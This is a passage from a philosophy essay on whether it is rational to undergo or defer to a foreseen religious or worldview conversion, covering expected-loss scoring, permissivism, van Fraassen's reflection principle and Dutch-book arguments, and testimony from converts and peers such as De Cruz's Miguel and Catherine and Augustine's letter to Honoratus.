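In the last row, he expects a positive result with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A positive result would raise his credence to 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. A negative result has a probability of 0.82 and would lower his credence to 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012. He would expect a loss of 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, and about 0.012 at a credence of 0.012. The average is 0.18 × 0.25 + 0.82 × 0.012, or about 0.055.

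By his present standards, then, he should take the test and refuse the jump, although either might leave him with a much higher credence in H. In general, someone with a credence of *p* expects a credence of *x* to have a loss of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)².

The second term is the penalty for moving away from *p* without evidence, and it is zero only if he stays where he is.

A change in how Peter weighs evidence is penalised in the same way. His final credence of 0.12 has an expected loss of about 0.10 by the standards he took to the retreat. Switching to 0.4, the credence of the woman who gave such experiences more weight, would raise the expected loss to about 0.18 by those same standards.

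None of this shows that the old standards are better. Someone who has already jumped to 0.6 expects a loss of 0.24 if she stays there and 0.49 if she goes back to 0.1, so by her new standards she should stay. The sceptic expects a loss of only 0.09, but that doesn't make him more accurate, because each of them calculates the loss from their own credence. The result also depends on squaring the errors. If the loss were the plain distance from the truth, a person with a credence of 0.1 would expect to do best by dropping to 0. Philosophers prefer scores like Brier's partly because they avoid this, so those scores aren't independent evidence that people should stick to their credences.

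The calculation is more useful for experiences that both provide evidence and change a person's standards, as a year in a religious community might. Suppose the year would be as informative as the test, but would also make the sceptic more inclined to believe religious claims. A positive result would leave his credence at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and a negative one at 0.1 instead of 0.012. By his present standards, the expected loss is about 0.063, which is still lower than the 0.09 he expects if he stays at home. But if the year would leave his credence at 0.9 after a positive result and at 0.5 even after a negative one, the expected loss is about 0.28, and he should stay away.

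So old standards can favour an experience that will change them, as long as the evidence is worth more than the distortion. This partly answers van Fraassen's worry, because it can be rational beforehand to risk a conversion. (Van Fraassen's reflection principle addresses a separate question, whether the sceptic should already move towards the credence he expects to have later.) The answer doesn't work for someone who is certain. Under the Brier score, a dogmatist with a credence of 0 in H expects a loss of 0 if he stays as he is. No test can improve on that, so the score favours Stand Pat for him.

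### If the evidence allows more than one answer

The sceptic might think his own credence is reasonable without thinking it is the only reasonable one. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Its opponents accept "uniqueness", the claim that a body of evidence always allows exactly one.

Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) defends permissivism partly by pointing out that uniqueness would require an exact number of black ravens, say 28, that is just enough to make it rational to believe that all ravens are black. Palaeontologists also seem to rationally disagree about what killed the dinosaurs while sharing the same evidence. One reply is that people never share quite all their evidence, since they have led different lives. Schoenfield answers that if such differences counted, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores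 in Ohio than a palaeontologist could claim to have relevant evidence about dinosaurs that the palaeontologist lacked.

People can also have different aims. As Lipton explains in *Epistemic Options*, van Fraassen takes from William James the point that someone who cared only about avoiding error would believe nothing, while someone who cared only about gaining truths would believe as much as possible. Everyone has to balance these aims, and van Fraassen thinks the principles of rationality, which rule out little more than inconsistency, don't determine how. On his view, someone who balances them badly is unwise but not irrational.

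Sophie Horowitz, quoted in *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement*, says that one of permissivism's main attractions is that it is supposed to explain how people can agree to disagree. The sceptic and the believer could then each regard the other as rational. But if the believer's view is equally rational, it is hard to see what would be wrong with the sceptic switching to it.

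Roger White argues against permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make conflicting beliefs rational. Suppose one pill makes people believe P and another makes them believe not-P, and that both beliefs are rational on the evidence. Taking a pill at random then seems as good as studying the evidence, since either way one ends up with a rational belief. White argues that it can't be as good, so the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

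Schoenfield answers that people think their own standards are more likely than the alternatives to lead them to the truth. If a pill changed the sceptic's belief but not his standards, he might end up with a belief that conflicts with them. If it changed his standards too, he would avoid that conflict, but he doesn't now think the new standards would be as good a guide to the truth. He should refuse the pill either way. He can grant that the believer is just as rational while thinking the believer is less likely to be right.

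He has no argument for this that doesn't rely on his own standards. Schoenfield admits this, and adds that someone who accepts uniqueness is in the same position, because she can't give an independent reason for thinking that her standards are the uniquely rational ones. This seems correct, but it makes the defence available to everyone, including the fundamentalist, who can use it to defend refusing the pill.

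Some philosophers think this answer fails. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that appealing to standards doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Dandelet (2023), in *Arbitrary switching and concern for truth*, asks what attitude people are supposed to have towards their standards, using two sisters from *Pride and Prejudice* as an example. On the same evidence, Elizabeth Bennet concludes that Mr Darcy has wronged Mr Wickham, while Jane, who is more afraid of error, suspends judgement. If Jane thinks everyone should be as cautious as she is, she thinks Elizabeth is making a mistake, and her view is hard to distinguish from uniqueness. If she thinks such caution is right only for people like herself, she has to explain why.

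A person might resist changing her worldview on the grounds that she would no longer be herself without her convictions. This gives her a reason to want to keep her central convictions, but no reason to think they are true. Dandelet points out that it also can't justify refusing a pill that would change some trivial opinion.

Dandelet's alternative compares caring about the truth to loving a person. A man who sees his wife drowning doesn't first check that morality permits him to save her before a stranger, and we would think less of him if he did. Similarly, Dandelet suggests, someone who cares about the truth is moved only by evidence when she decides what to believe, and she is glad to be like this. She refuses the pill because it isn't evidence, so she doesn't have to rank her standards above anyone else's. This explains the refusal more simply than Schoenfield's account does, but it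 doesn't settle what she should do about an experience that would supply evidence and change her standards at the same time.

Callahan (2019), in *Epistemic Existentialism*, also wants to defend permissivism against the charge of arbitrariness. She denies that a person's framework for weighing evidence is just a passive fact about their psychology, and the name of her view suggests that the person's own commitments play a part. If they do, the sceptic could perhaps commit to the believer's framework. But he would still need a reason to do so, and the fact that he is permitted to isn't one.

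Permissivism therefore doesn't license a bare switch, but it does make it harder to criticise someone who has already switched. Schoenfield discusses a woman who learns that she finds the arguments for God convincing only because she grew up in a religious community, and that if she had grown up elsewhere she would have been an atheist on the same evidence. If both upbringings would have given her rational standards, Schoenfield argues, she was going to end up with a rational belief either way, so the discovery needn't reduce her confidence much. If she had to give up any belief whose truth she couldn't vouch for independently, she would have to give up every belief on which the evidence permits disagreement, however she came to hold it.

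The same reasoning seems to apply to a convert whose new standards came from an accident or an illness, provided those standards are rational. She had no reason to want the change beforehand and has no special reason to undo it now.

### Standards that fail by their own test

Stenmark (2024), in *Choosing a Worldview*, notes that people inherit their ideas of a good reason along with the rest of their worldview. He thinks they should treat their existing beliefs as innocent until proven guilty, because they have nowhere else to start. Disagreement from intelligent, honest and well-informed neighbours should make them less confident, but it doesn't oblige them to change their worldview, since such people disagree with every alternative too. They should change it when they find good reasons to, and they can find those reasons using the standards they already hold.

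Scientific revolutions often begin when a theory persistently fails to deal with the problems it creates. Discussing *The Empirical Stance*, Lipton emphasises Kuhn's point that this failure gives some scientists a motive to try something completely different. They don't need the new theory's standards to see the failure. Similarly, some former communists and kibbutz members questioned their ideals only after disliking the results.

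Suppose a man belongs to a group whose teacher predicts events, and trusting the teacher is one of his epistemic standards. His credence is 0.95 that the teacher has a gift, in which case each prediction has a 0.9 chance of coming true. Otherwise the teacher is guessing, and each has a 0.5 chance. Four predictions in a row then fail. The probability of this was 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 if the teacher has a gift and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 if he is guessing. The man's new credence in the gift should be

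(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.0625),

or about 0.03. He has nearly lost his trust in the teacher by conditionalizing on credences he held while he was a devoted follower. A rule such as "alarming forecasts about technology usually fail", which someone might use to dismiss AI risk, is open to the same kind of test.

A standard can also fail when applied to itself. Hilary Putnam's early materialism included the claim that only science gives genuine knowledge, but it is hard to see which experiment could have established that. Van Fraassen makes a similar criticism of empiricists who say that experience is the only source of information about the world. According to the review of *The Empirical Stance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he compares their slogan with the Protestant rule that Scripture alone has authority. The rule protects orthodox doctrine from rivals, but it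 also counts against any part of the doctrine that turns out to be somebody's interpretation, so following it strictly could eliminate the doctrine bit by bit until none is left.

Van Fraassen thinks that experience affects scientific theories in the same way. The observations that support a theory also show how far it goes beyond them, which makes the theory easier to give up. Lipton objects that this doesn't make the new theory any more intelligible to someone who finds it absurd. The objection also applies to failed predictions, which can give the man a reason to stop trusting his teacher without showing him whom to trust instead.

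Reasonable people may choose differently at this point. As Lipton describes Kuhn's view, scientists in a revolution have to compare an old theory that has many successes and some stubborn failures with a new one that has a few striking successes but is otherwise undeveloped. They are weighing achievement against promise, and some will think the old theory can still recover. A person who is losing a faith may face the same comparison. She knows what her religion has and hasn't explained, but she may know the alternative only from a few books and a new friend.

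Some standards are protected from this kind of failure. Suppose the man believes that a gifted teacher would test his followers by letting half of his predictions appear to fail. Four apparent failures now have a probability of 0.0625 whether or not the teacher has a gift, so the man's credence stays at 0.95, and a hundred more failures at the same odds wouldn't change it. If he ever leaves the group, it will probably be for a reason unrelated to the predictions, such as his sister asking him to come home for the summer.

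## Should one defer now to what one expects to believe after converting?

If someone knew what tomorrow's newspaper would report about an election, he would believe it today. A sceptic who is fairly sure that a year in a religious community would leave him believing in God might wonder whether he should likewise believe now what he would believe then. By then he would have had another year to think, and he would know things he doesn't know now.

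Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this kind in 1984, which he called the reflection principle:

P(H | my later credence in H is r) = r.

On the supposition that her credence in a claim H will later be r, a person should already have a credence of r in H. When she doesn't know what her later credence will be, as is usual, her present credence should equal her expected later credence, which is the average of the credences she might have, each weighted by the probability that she will have it.

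The sceptic's test in the previous section fits the rule. His two possible later credences, 0.5 and 0.012, weighted by their probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82, average out at his present 0.1, so he expects his credence to move but doesn't expect it to rise or fall on average. (The same rule limits how far someone can expect her worry about AI to grow without being more worried already.)

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces on the evening news that the chance of rain is 50%. According to his own manual, any data that could come in overnight would bring the figure below 20% by morning. The evening forecast is clearly flawed, and he should lower it at once, because he already knows that the new data will bring it down.

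The rule is much less attractive when applied to conversion. If the sceptic thinks there is an even chance that he will end the year with a credence of 0.9 in God, then under the rule he should have a credence of at least 0.45 before the year begins.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Van Fraassen's original argument was that anyone who violates the principle will accept a series of bets that each look fair to them at the time but together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a series a Dutch book.

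*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the bets in general terms. The version here uses invented numbers and assumes that someone can settle bets about God. The sceptic thinks there is an even chance that he will come home with a credence of 0.9 that God exists. His current credence is 0.1, and it is still 0.1 on the supposition that he will come home with the higher one.

1. Before he leaves, he sells a bookmaker a ticket for £10 that pays £100 if God exists. The sale is void unless he comes home with a credence of 0.9.
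2. He also bets £40 at even odds that he will come home with a credence of 0.9.
3. If he does, he buys the ticket back for £90, which by then seems a fair price.

If he converts, he loses £80 on the ticket and wins £40 on the side bet. If he doesn't, the ticket sale is void and he loses £40 on the side bet. He loses £40 either way, so the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about God to profit.

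This argument worried philosophers partly because David Lewis had used a very similar one to defend conditionalization. If the bets show that people should conditionalize, they seem to show that people should obey the reflection principle too.

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on betting arguments, because he thought they depended on an oversimplified model of how people decide. One of his own examples gives another reason for caution. A boy thinks one toy block is worth three marbles, but he knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He would swap three marbles for a block now and give nine blocks to get them back next year, a certain loss of eight blocks. It isn't irrational for the boy to expect his tastes to change, but he shouldn't trade with someone who offers him these swaps.

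### Opinions as commitments

In his later defence of the principle, van Fraassen compares having an opinion to having an intention. Suppose a man proposes to a woman, and she replies that she fully intends to marry him and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage. Both statements may be true, but he would have reason to worry, because she is talking about her intention as if it were somebody else's when he wanted her to commit herself.

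According to van Fraassen, people should take a similar attitude to their later opinions. Someone who manages her opinions responsibly is committed to changing them only in ways she can endorse, so she can't calmly predict that she will come to believe in God for bad reasons. He relates this to G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences like "It will rain tomorrow, and I don't believe it will", which could easily be true of someone even though nobody could coherently believe it about herself.

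This makes the principle more than arithmetic, but also makes it depend on how much control people have. A bank treasurer should promise not to steal, but the bank's insurers will still consider how often treasurers steal.

### Drugs, dinners and Sirens

The reflection principle has many apparent counterexamples, which Briggs sorts into six kinds. In one, from David Christensen (1991), a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. According to the principle, a man who is certain that he will take LSQ tonight should already be 99% confident that he can fly, but the fact that he will take the drug is no evidence that he can.

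Forgetting causes a different problem for deferring to one's later beliefs. In William Talbott's example, someone eating spaghetti for dinner knows that he will later forget what he ate that evening. He will remember only that he has spaghetti about one evening in ten, so his later credence that he had it that evening will be 0.1. He shouldn't lower his credence to 0.1 now, while he is eating spaghetti.

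The literary example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing. He believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe, while listening, that it would bring him peace and happiness. He has his crew tie him to the mast rather than defer to this later opinion.

Van Fraassen replies that there are two possibilities in every such case. The person may be so badly impaired that he won't really have opinions, any more than someone who talks in his sleep or repeats what a hypnotist has planted in his mind. In that case, the principle doesn't apply. Otherwise, he will still be in control, and he should commit himself to changing his mind only for good reasons.

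To illustrate the second possibility, van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism. She isn't a materialist, but she learns that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should respond that, having been warned, she will take care not to become a materialist for bad reasons. Similarly, people who predict rain when their chilblains hurt start to require more pain before predicting it if the condition gets worse.

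He suggests that a year after a forgotten meal, a person should have an opinion about how often they ate a given food but no definite opinion about whether they ate it on any particular day. That seems wrong, because someone who knows that they ate spaghetti on one evening in ten, and knows nothing else about a given evening, has good reason for a credence of 0.1 that they ate it that evening.

The dilemma works better for drugs than for conversion. A convert usually isn't impaired. She can hold down a job and carry on an argument, and her new opinions are as much hers as the old ones were. She may have promised beforehand to change her mind only for good reasons and sincerely think she kept the promise, because her idea of a good reason has changed too. If nine out of ten people who made the same promise converted anyway, the next person to make it shouldn't put much trust in it.

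### Trusting a later self who has learned something

Briggs keeps the principle but restricts it. People should defer to their later credences if they are certain that they will conditionalize on what they learn and that what they learn will be true.

The restricted principle follows from the rules of probability, given a few idealising assumptions, such as that people know their own credences. Suppose several pieces of evidence would each leave a woman with a credence of r in H. If she is certain to conditionalize, each of them must already support a credence of r by her present standards. So learning only that she will receive one of them, and not which one, also supports a credence of r. The second condition is needed because she might become certain of something false, and then the fact that she will believe it would not imply that it is true.

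The man who takes LSQ fails to meet these conditions, as does the forgetful diner. Hardly anyone meets them perfectly. For everyone else, Briggs offers a corrected version:

P(H | my later credence in H is r) = r − D,

where D is how much too high the person now expects r to be, given what she will have learned. If the man's credence that he can fly is 0.001 and LSQ is no evidence either way, D is 0.989. His credence should stay at 0.001.

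Briggs also describes William James University, where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. An agnostic is considering a PhD there, and he is 90% confident that the place would make him a theist. Whether he should defer to that later self depends on how he regards the university. If he thinks it would ruin his judgement, he shouldn't. If he thinks it would teach him to notice good evidence that he now overlooks, he should, and he may also think it would do a bit of both. (Daniel Garber has a related worry about Pascal's advice to acquire faith through practice.)

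The sceptic and the believer will therefore put different values on D for the same year of prayer. The formula can't settle their disagreement, but it shows what they disagree about. It also allows for people who think their present standards are poor. A woman who knows that she is bad at statistics can trust the opinions she would have after a good course, for the same reason she would trust a statistician today. But she can't trust those opinions merely because they will be her own.

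### Why the bets prove too much

If the reflection principle needs restricting, something must be wrong with the argument that people who violate it will lose money. Briggs answers that a guaranteed loss can reveal either incoherence, as when someone believes both that it is Tuesday and that it isn't, or self-doubt, as when someone only suspects that some of her beliefs contradict each other, which may well be true.

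Briggs tells them apart by holding a person's bets fixed and considering every way the world could be, including ways in which she wouldn't have made those bets. An incoherent person's bets lose in every one of these cases. Suppose the sceptic doesn't in fact convert, so he makes only the first two bets. If he had converted but his bets were the same, he would have £10 for the ticket and £40 from the side bet. He would owe £100 if God existed, but otherwise he would be £50 ahead.

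The bets therefore show only that he suspects he will stop responding properly to evidence. That suspicion needn't be a fault, because if there is some chance that he will be drugged or worn down, he ought to allow for it.

Michael Rescorla (2016) reaches a similar conclusion in another way in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. He points out that the bookmaker has to offer the last bet if and only if the sceptic really has a credence of 0.9. If the sceptic has converted but the bookmaker thinks he hasn't, there is no offer to sell the ticket back, and the sceptic again ends up £50 ahead if there is no God. Asking the sceptic won't remove this risk, since people can be wrong about their own credences. A defence lawyer, for example, may convince himself that he thinks his client is innocent when, deep down, he doesn't.

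Rescorla also proves a more general result about situations in which a person and a bookmaker become certain of the same evidence, which might be false. A bookmaker can then guarantee a profit from anyone who plans to update by a rule other than conditionalization, but not from a person who conditionalizes and obeys the laws of probability, even if she violates the reflection principle. Van Fraassen had argued that anyone who conditionalizes satisfies the principle automatically. Following Jonathan Weisberg, Rescorla replies that this holds only if she is also certain that she will conditionalize and that she will know her own credences, and a rational person might doubt both.

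Anna Mahtani has also criticised the betting argument. By Rescorla's account, she proposed in 2015 that a real Dutch book should lose money however we interpret the non-logical words in the bets, and van Fraassen's doesn't. Rescorla objects that people bet on what a sentence means, so it doesn't matter what would happen if it meant something else. This objection seems right. In an earlier paper, Mahtani considered limiting the reflection principle to people who will know their later credence, but found this version no more plausible. A man on LSQ, for example, may know that he is 99% confident he can fly, so the limit wouldn't exclude his case.

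Mahtani's earlier point suggests that Briggs has the better diagnosis. Rescorla shows that the sceptic's loss isn't guaranteed, but a bookmaker who judged people's credences correctly 99 times out of 100 could still make a good living from him. Briggs explains why even a guaranteed loss wouldn't show that the sceptic had made a mistake. In a later reply to Rescorla, van Fraassen defends some of the principles that Rescorla rejects, treating them as practical requirements on anyone who sets out to manage her opinions. Even if he is right, a person can accept these requirements and still doubt that she will meet them.

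### One's own conversion as evidence

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.05 in a group's central claim, H. She thinks that if she joined, she would convert with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false, since the members are persuasive either way. Converts hold H with a credence of 0.8. The probability that she would convert is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.045 + 0.285 = 0.33.

Her expected later credence in H is at least 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, even if she would have zero credence in H after failing to convert. That is more than five times her present credence, so she violates the reflection principle.

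She is right to violate it. If she learned only that she was going to convert, her credence in H should rise to 0.045/0.33, or about 0.14, which makes Briggs's D about 0.66. If she learned only that she wasn't going to convert, it should fall to 0.005/0.67, or about 0.007. Weighted by the probabilities of converting and not converting, these credences average 0.05, and hers should stay there for now because she doesn't know which will happen.

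The result depends on how much more likely she is to convert if H is true:

| Chance of converting if H is true | Chance of converting if H is false | Credence in H, given that she will convert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.80 |

In the first row, her conversion is no evidence that the claim is true. The same goes for the sceptic's conversion if a year of prayer would convince him whether or not the belief is true. The converts' credence of 0.8 is right only in the last row, where about one person in eighty would convert if the claim were false. A foreseen conversion therefore deserves weight in proportion to how much it depends on the truth of the new belief.

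She may have little idea what these chances are, and the members will probably say that nobody would stay if H were false. But she can look at other groups. If ten groups with incompatible creeds each convert about a third of the people who join them, at least nine of the creeds are false, so false creeds evidently convert about a third of recruits. Unless she has reason to think a true creed would convert a larger share, her case is close to the first row.

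The figure of 0.14 is for someone who knows only that she will convert. Once she has joined, she will also know what persuaded her, which could justify a higher or lower credence. Briggs discusses a similar example about a magician called Persi. You are 90% certain that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that if he says "heads", you will be completely convinced. Supposing that you will be convinced of heads, your credence in heads should now be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, because if he is guessing he has an even chance of being right. Now suppose Persi talks faster when he is guessing. Then your credence should be 1 if he speaks slowly and 0.5 if he speaks quickly, although you will be equally convinced in both cases.

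A convert can likewise ask what changed her mind. If it was an argument she has since checked with people outside the group, her credence should perhaps be well above 0.14, but 0.14 may be too high if it was three weeks of singing and very little sleep. It would help her to decide before joining which of these she would count as a good reason, since conversion may change how she judges them.

Sometimes a person should defer now to a change of mind they foresee. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence straight away if she expects to receive true evidence that isn't misleading and to respond to it properly. The same applies to losing a faith. A student at a Bible college may know that most people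 who take the course on the origins of the Pentateuch stop believing that Moses wrote it. He should become less confident before the first lecture if he thinks good evidence persuades them, but he can stay as confident as he was if he thinks the lecturer bullies them into it.

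## What can converts tell people who have not converted?

The Bible college student can ask people who have already taken the course what the lectures will do to him. They could tell him that their lives are better for having changed their minds, or that Moses didn't write the Pentateuch. A convert may be right about one of these claims and wrong about the other. A person can flourish in a church whose creed is false, or lose her faith for good reasons and be lonely for years.

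### Testimony that the new life is good

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, supposes for the sake of argument that nobody can imagine parenthood in advance, and argues that people could still choose rationally by relying on what parents tell them. Her example of a mysterious box resembles the Mystery Closet, but she adds that the people who opened the box don't seem deluded and appear to be living more fulfilling lives. A convert's friends can often check whether the same is true of him, because they knew him before he converted.

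Harman also describes Cecile, who can't imagine the devotion parents feel or how little sleep they get. Friends with children and older friends who never had any can tell her what they have gained and lost, but their information may be incomplete. For a long time, people didn't talk publicly about how common postpartum depression is, and Harman thinks women still say too little about how hard breastfeeding can be. In her view, missing information may make Cecile's decision worse but not irrational, because rationality depends on the evidence a person has. That seems right, although if Cecile knows that parents keep quiet about such things, her evidence includes that fact too.

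Harman's main worry is about attachment. Parents love the children they have, so, like Deborah, they may be glad of a choice that was a bad one. Similarly, deaf adults may be glad they grew up deaf, but Harman says this doesn't show that their lives are as good as they would have been with hearing. (It doesn't show that they are worse either, and many disability advocates deny that they are.)

Converts become attached to a congregation, to a spouse they met there and to the people they have become. Harman advises asking for the reasons behind a convert's judgement of the conversion. If he says only that he can't bear the thought of being his old self, he tells the listener little. A description of what he gained, what he lost and how his life was going before is more useful.

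Paul's objection about authenticity applies here too. *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew 2017) quotes a passage from the 2014 book in which Paul says that giving up the first-person perspective in order to be rational would be “a form of self-denial”. But the book's opening chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, treats weighing advice and testimony from one's own point of view as part of deciding personally, and contrasts this with relying solely on facts about how people in general respond. Paul still denies that other people's ratings can replace Cecile's own, but Cecile's friends also tell her what they valued and why, and she can decide how much of it applies to her.

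Some converts claim that their new life is morally better, as a new vegan might. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore the view that people should never form a moral judgement on someone else's word but may sometimes revise one. On this view, the vegan's testimony is "higher-order" evidence. It bears on how well her listener has judged whether eating meat is wrong, not on the question itself, but it can still give him a reason to reconsider.

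### The people who left

Cecile can easily find people without children. A visitor to a religious community will find it harder to meet people who tried it and left, and the members are unlikely to introduce them. Suppose that 100 people have joined. Sixty are still there and content, while 40 have left, 30 of whom came to harm in the community, perhaps by losing their savings or their marriages. What the visitor hears depends on whom she asks:

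| Whom she asks | Number of people | Share who came to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only current members | 60 | 0% |
| Only former members | 40 | 75% |
| Everyone who joined | 100 | 30% |

If she talks only to members, she misses a 30% rate of harm, even if all of them are honest. She would learn no more about the leavers by interviewing all sixty members than by interviewing six. Just learning how many people left would help. If she knows that 40 out of 100 did, and assumes that the contented members are unharmed, she can work out that the rate of harm could be as high as 40%.

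Even 30% may be the wrong figure for her, because an average can mislead someone who belongs to an unusual group, as Sarah Moss's example of women who decline an epidural showed. Suppose that 40 of the 100 arrived as sceptics and 24 of them came to harm, compared with 6 of the 60 who already half believed. The rate of harm is then 60% for sceptics and 10% for the others, so a sceptical visitor should use 60%.

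As Pettigrew explains it, Moss thinks that a credence can count as knowledge, and that only such a credence can give someone a reason to act. If the visitor bases her credence on the overall rate but can't rule out that she belongs to a relevant group with a different rate, her credence isn't knowledge. More of these groups become relevant when the stakes are high.

Pettigrew replies that she can build this doubt into her credence. Suppose she thinks sceptics are equally likely to have a 60% rate of harm or the general rate of 30%. Her credence that she would be harmed should then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Pettigrew accepts that this may not be knowledge, but he thinks Moss's standard is too strict. By that standard, hardly anyone facing a high-stakes decision could know that rain is at least 50% likely in the next ten minutes, because hardly anyone knows all the causes involved. He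 seems to be right, and a credence of 0.45 is high enough for a cautious person to decide against visiting.

People can also be too quick to think they are exceptions. Some hear that many parents are dissatisfied and tell themselves they knew it wouldn't be that way for them. L. A. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy call this “simply a rationalization”, in a passage the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025). Gelman thinks the decision to try for a child can be made rationally. Whether someone is rationalising surely depends on her evidence. If the visitor expects to be one of the contented members, she should be able to say what she has in common with them.

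### A friend who changes her mind

Testimony that the new view is true raises different problems. Helen De Cruz, in *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement* (2018), imagines two philosophers, Miguel and Catherine, who have been friends since graduate school. Both grew up in liberal surroundings where atheism was common, know the main arguments about God, and agree that the case against is stronger. When they meet after a year apart, Catherine has become a theist. Miguel asks why, but she has time to say only that she changed her mind.

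Until then, Miguel considered Catherine his epistemic peer, meaning roughly someone as likely as he was to be right about the question. Philosophers disagree about whether people should become less confident when a peer disagrees with them. David Christensen proposes the independence principle, which bars Miguel from using the reasoning behind his own belief to assess Catherine's when he is deciding whether to change his mind.

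The principle works well when two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and one calculates each share as £43 and the other as £45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, the first can't dismiss the second's answer on the grounds that the correct answer is £43. But if a friend sincerely claimed that 2 + 2 = 5, people would remain just as sure that it is 4 and conclude that something was wrong with the friend.

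De Cruz points out that people react differently to different conversions. When someone joins Scientology, his friends may decide he has lost his judgement, but they may think a friend drawn to Judaism could be right. Their reaction seems to depend on what they already find believable, and the independence principle was meant to exclude that influence.

Miguel could look for evidence unrelated to God, such as whether Catherine still argues well about other subjects. De Cruz cites research suggesting that conversion changes people's goals, feelings and attitudes more than their personality traits, so Catherine may be as careful as ever. But she may have changed what she counts as evidence about God. Miguel can't tell whether that is an improvement without relying on his own view of religious evidence, so it is hard to say whether she is still his peer.

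De Cruz argues that Miguel learns something specific from Catherine's conversion, namely that a person with much the same background as his, whose judgement he respected, has changed her mind. He already knew that most people in the world believe in God and that, in a survey De Cruz cites, 73% of academic philosophers were atheists. One more theist hardly changes these figures, so he might think he has learned nothing new. But unlike a lifelong believer, who may never have felt the force of Miguel's reasons for atheism, Catherine once felt it and no longer finds those reasons sufficient.

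De Cruz therefore thinks Miguel should at least email the convert and ask for her reasons, in case she has thought of something he hasn't. This seems clearly right, since an email takes almost no effort and he will probably learn far more from her answer than from the fact that she converted.

De Cruz also thinks it is reasonable to give friends' testimony extra weight, because people who wish us well are less likely to deceive us. But their goodwill doesn't make them less likely to be mistaken. Personal bonds are also one of the main routes into new religious groups, so a rule of trusting friends would favor whichever group befriended a person first. Friendship therefore gives Miguel more reason to listen patiently than to agree.

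### Causes that have nothing to do with truth

Suppose Catherine replies that she began going to church with a new friend and gradually came to believe. Miguel may suspect that the friendship explains her belief. The philosopher Katia Vavova calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. De Cruz mentions a study of young French converts to Islam, several of whom thought that regular prayer, food rules and Ramadan would make them more disciplined. They may have been right, but that isn't evidence that Islam is true.

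A person who discovers an irrelevant influence on her belief doesn't always have to change her mind. According to Vavova, it depends on whether the discovery gives her a good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Discovering brainwashing or wishful thinking does, because both tend to produce false beliefs whatever the subject. It is less clear that discovering an ordinary mixture of friendship and personal need does. De Cruz adds that such causes seem no worse than those behind most people's original beliefs, such as their parents' religion. Miguel's earlier beliefs, for example, may have come from growing up among atheists.

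This is a fair reply to an unbeliever who thinks that only converts' beliefs have suspicious causes. But sharing the problem doesn't make either side's beliefs more reliable. If Miguel and Catherine each believe mainly what the people around them believe, perhaps both should be less confident. They can do better by looking for reasons that would persuade someone whose friends believe something else.

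### Augustine writes to Honoratus

De Cruz's example of how a convert should argue is a letter that Augustine wrote in 391, *The Usefulness of Belief*. As a young man, Augustine had followed Manichaeism, a rival religion to Catholic Christianity, and had persuaded his friend Honoratus, with much difficulty, to join him. Now he was a Catholic and wanted Honoratus to follow him again. Honoratus had reason to hesitate, since Augustine admitted that he had been wrong the last time.

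In the letter, Augustine returns to the Manichaeans' reasons for rejecting Catholic teaching, especially supposed contradictions between the Old and New Testaments, and argues that these reasons are weaker than he and his friend had thought. He doesn't offer his conversion as evidence. He also recalls Faustus, a celebrated Manichaean who was supposed to settle all their difficulties. When Faustus came, Augustine found him no better than the others, apart from his eloquence.

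Augustine's other main argument is that the Manichaeans fail by their own standard. They promised reasons for even their most obscure doctrines, but he thinks people have to start by trusting someone. A child can't work out by reason who his father is and has to take his mother's word for it. Augustine adds that anyone who thought it shameful to believe things on trust couldn't have a friend.

Honoratus could check much of this for himself, since he could compare the biblical passages and he knew about Faustus. He could also accept these arguments without accepting Catholicism, and Augustine says at the end that he has neither refuted Manichaean doctrine nor defended Catholic doctrine. The argument about trust is less useful to him, because even if everyone must trust some authority, he still needs a reason to trust the Catholic Church in particular.

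De Cruz thinks the letter also let Augustine show himself that he was better placed than before. Even if he wasn't yet justified in believing Catholic doctrine, he had found that his old reasons for rejecting it were inadequate. A convert can demonstrate this modest kind of progress to someone who hasn't converted.

### Disagreeing with one's former self

Unlike Augustine, a convert who has only come to see the same facts in a new light may have no new reasons to give. She usually feels that she has advanced, just as her relatives feel that she has gone backwards, but she has no neutral position from which to compare the two outlooks. Blanchard and Paul conclude that she isn't in a position to know that she has advanced, and that her former self is a peer who disagrees with her.

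They treat the convert's case like any other disagreement between peers. If it is reasonable to stand firm when a peer disagrees, the convert may fully endorse her new beliefs, even though she has no independent reason to think she is better placed than before. If people ought to lower their confidence in such cases, she should too. Suppose her credence in God was 0.1 before she converted and is 0.9 now. Splitting the difference would leave her at 0.5, which is much less confidence than most converts express to their friends.

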